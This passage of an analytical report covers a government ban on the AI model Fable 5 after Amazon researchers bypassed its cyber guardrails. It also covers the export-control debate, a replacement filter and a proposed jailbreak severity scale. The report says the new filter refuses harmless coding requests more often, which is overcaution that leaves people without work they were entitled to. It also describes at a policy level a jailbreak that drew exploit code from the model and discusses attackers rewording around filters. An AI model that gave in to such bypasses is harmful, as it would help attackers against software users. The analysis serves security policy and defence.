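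The letter's signatories described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They argued that the bypass only enabled secure code review, which defenders do every day, and that Chinese open-weight models were months behind the best American ones. In their view, taking Fable 5 away therefore hurt people repairing software without stopping anyone who wanted to attack it. They asked for evidence-based rules made through a democratic process. They also wanted transparent enforcement that gave companies enough time to fix problems (Defense One, 2026).

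Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security start-up Embroidery, wrote that the letter's statements contradicted each other. They are in some tension. Defenders who lose Mythos-class models can use something else if those models are not uniquely good, and if the loss is a serious blow, attackers presumably gain something from having them too. The signatories could answer that a modest advantage is worth more to defenders, who can check their own code before releasing it, but that depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws. Korman also noted that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway.

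Davi Ottenheimer, a veteran security specialist, opposed the export controls but also criticised some of the signatories, saying they were now playing down offensive abilities of Mythos that they had previously presented as a threat. His position shows that an expert could take the danger seriously and still think the government chose the wrong remedy.

Moussouris drew on an earlier mistake with export controls. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered people who shared information about software flaws to fix them. She spent years helping to negotiate exemptions. The episode is good evidence that hasty controls can harm defenders, but it doesn't show whether Fable 5 was safe.

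Most people in this argument had a stake in it. Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to list its shares. Stamos is chief product officer at the security company Corridor, and other signatories work for companies that build or use AI tools, including Google and Nvidia. Willison (2026) quotes The Atlantic as reporting that Anthropic wasn't paying Moussouris, but the company did choose her to read the paper. On the other hand, she advises the Commerce Department, which she was publicly criticising.

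Amazon, however, stood to lose money if Fable 5 disappeared. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* calls it Anthropic's largest investor and cloud host. This financial stake makes it more likely that the concern was sincere. But Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected his call to lead to export controls, and he told Bessent that he was worried about every leading model, not just Anthropic's.

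### The new filter and its price

Anthropic worked with the government to train a filter that targets the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When the filter blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it doesn't measure how well the filter would handle a request that an attacker reworded to avoid it. Anthropic also says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed both were extraordinarily strong. If this is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly even of the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed.

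The filter also appears to prevent little in the cases that caused the ban, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic reports can find the same flaws and write the same exploit code. The filter can only make a difference with flaws that Fable 5 could find and Opus 4.8 could not. Attackers would most like to know about those flaws, but defenders would also want to know about them.

The filter also refuses harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic admits this but gives no figure in its announcement, so outsiders can't weigh the extra refusals against the filter's benefit. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, users had already complained that the model was too restrictive when it first came out.

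Moussouris predicted in June that any repair would make the model less useful for defence, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she argues that it did. She worries most about organisations that need help with security but will never qualify for Mythos. She also expects other American developers to adopt oversensitive filters to avoid being singled out. She compares the situation to the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and web browsers shipped with weak ciphers that attackers could break.

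The comparison is imperfect because strong encryption mainly protects people, whereas a tool for finding flaws directly helps both attackers and defenders. Moussouris objects only to the guardrails most likely to block defenders.

### A shared scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate the severity of the bypass. Anthropic is developing a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

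An assessor scores a jailbreak on capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability, then adds the scores to get a provisional level. The assessor cannot lower that level but can raise it, for instance if the jailbreak has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick way to block it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

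Because of that last rule, the two sides could accept the same scale and still rate the Amazon bypass very differently. The bypass worked on several flaws, so it had some breadth. It needed manual work, which would lower its score for ease of weaponisation, but anyone could learn the wording from the press within days. If weaker models could do everything that Fable 5 did, the capability gain was zero and the provisional level is CJS-0, whatever the other scores. If the official who spoke to Fox Business was right, the bypass gave people the full abilities of Mythos and belongs near the top of the scale.

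Measuring the gain against other available tools can also hide a risk that companies share. If several companies release models with the same dangerous ability and equally weak guardrails, a jailbreak of any one model adds little to what attackers can get from the others. Each company could then report a low score while the public became less safe. The comparison is sensible for deciding whether to withdraw one model, but a government also needs to know whether the industry's models together pose too much risk.

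In autumn 2026 Anthropic's website still described the scale as an early draft. The page mentions feedback from partners and the government but doesn't name any organisation that has adopted the scale. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also opened a programme where researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. That should at least give the company more cases to try the scale on.

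### When a bypass should take a model off the market

For jailbreaks with the top severity rating, such as one that criminals are using to cripple banks or power grids, Anthropic promises to begin "preliminary mitigations" immediately. It does not commit to withdrawing the model or say when it would.

Withdrawing a model makes sense if a bypass gives attackers something important that they can't get elsewhere, and if the developer can't close it fast enough by other means. A developer can often take a less drastic step first, such as temporarily blocking a whole class of requests, or restricting them to verified customers, while it trains a better filter. Honest users would lose those functions for a while but keep the rest of the model. On the evidence made public, the Amazon bypass met neither condition, and the government's order also removed Fable 5 from people who used it for work unrelated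 to security.

That evidence has a serious gap, though. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, and weaker models could find the ones that Fable 5 found. Anthropic finds this reassuring, but it may only mean that the flaws were easy to find. If so, the test shows little about whether someone who got past the guardrails could have used Fable 5 to find harder ones.

A better test would use flaws that Mythos 5 can find without guardrails and other public models can't. The testers would try the bypass on Fable 5 and count how many of these flaws the model found and how many it could exploit. If it found almost none, the filters would be working where they matter most, and the case for withdrawal would be weak. If it found most of them, Sacks would have been right to worry, however unimpressive the original demonstration was. Anthropic and the government could run this test, since both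 can get access to Mythos 5. The flaws would have to stay secret until they were fixed.

Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, so it could gather more evidence by searching for others who had used the same technique before the shutdown and checking what they obtained. Finding one attacker who had obtained a new way into a major bank's systems would justify much more drastic action than finding a hundred programmers who had obtained repaired code.

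If a bypass is dangerous, officials can't wait weeks for a careful study while people copy it, but a 90-minute deadline leaves no time for any test. Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, so the company and the government could prepare a set of difficult flaws before each launch. They could then try any reported bypass on those flaws within a day or so, before deciding whether to withdraw the model.
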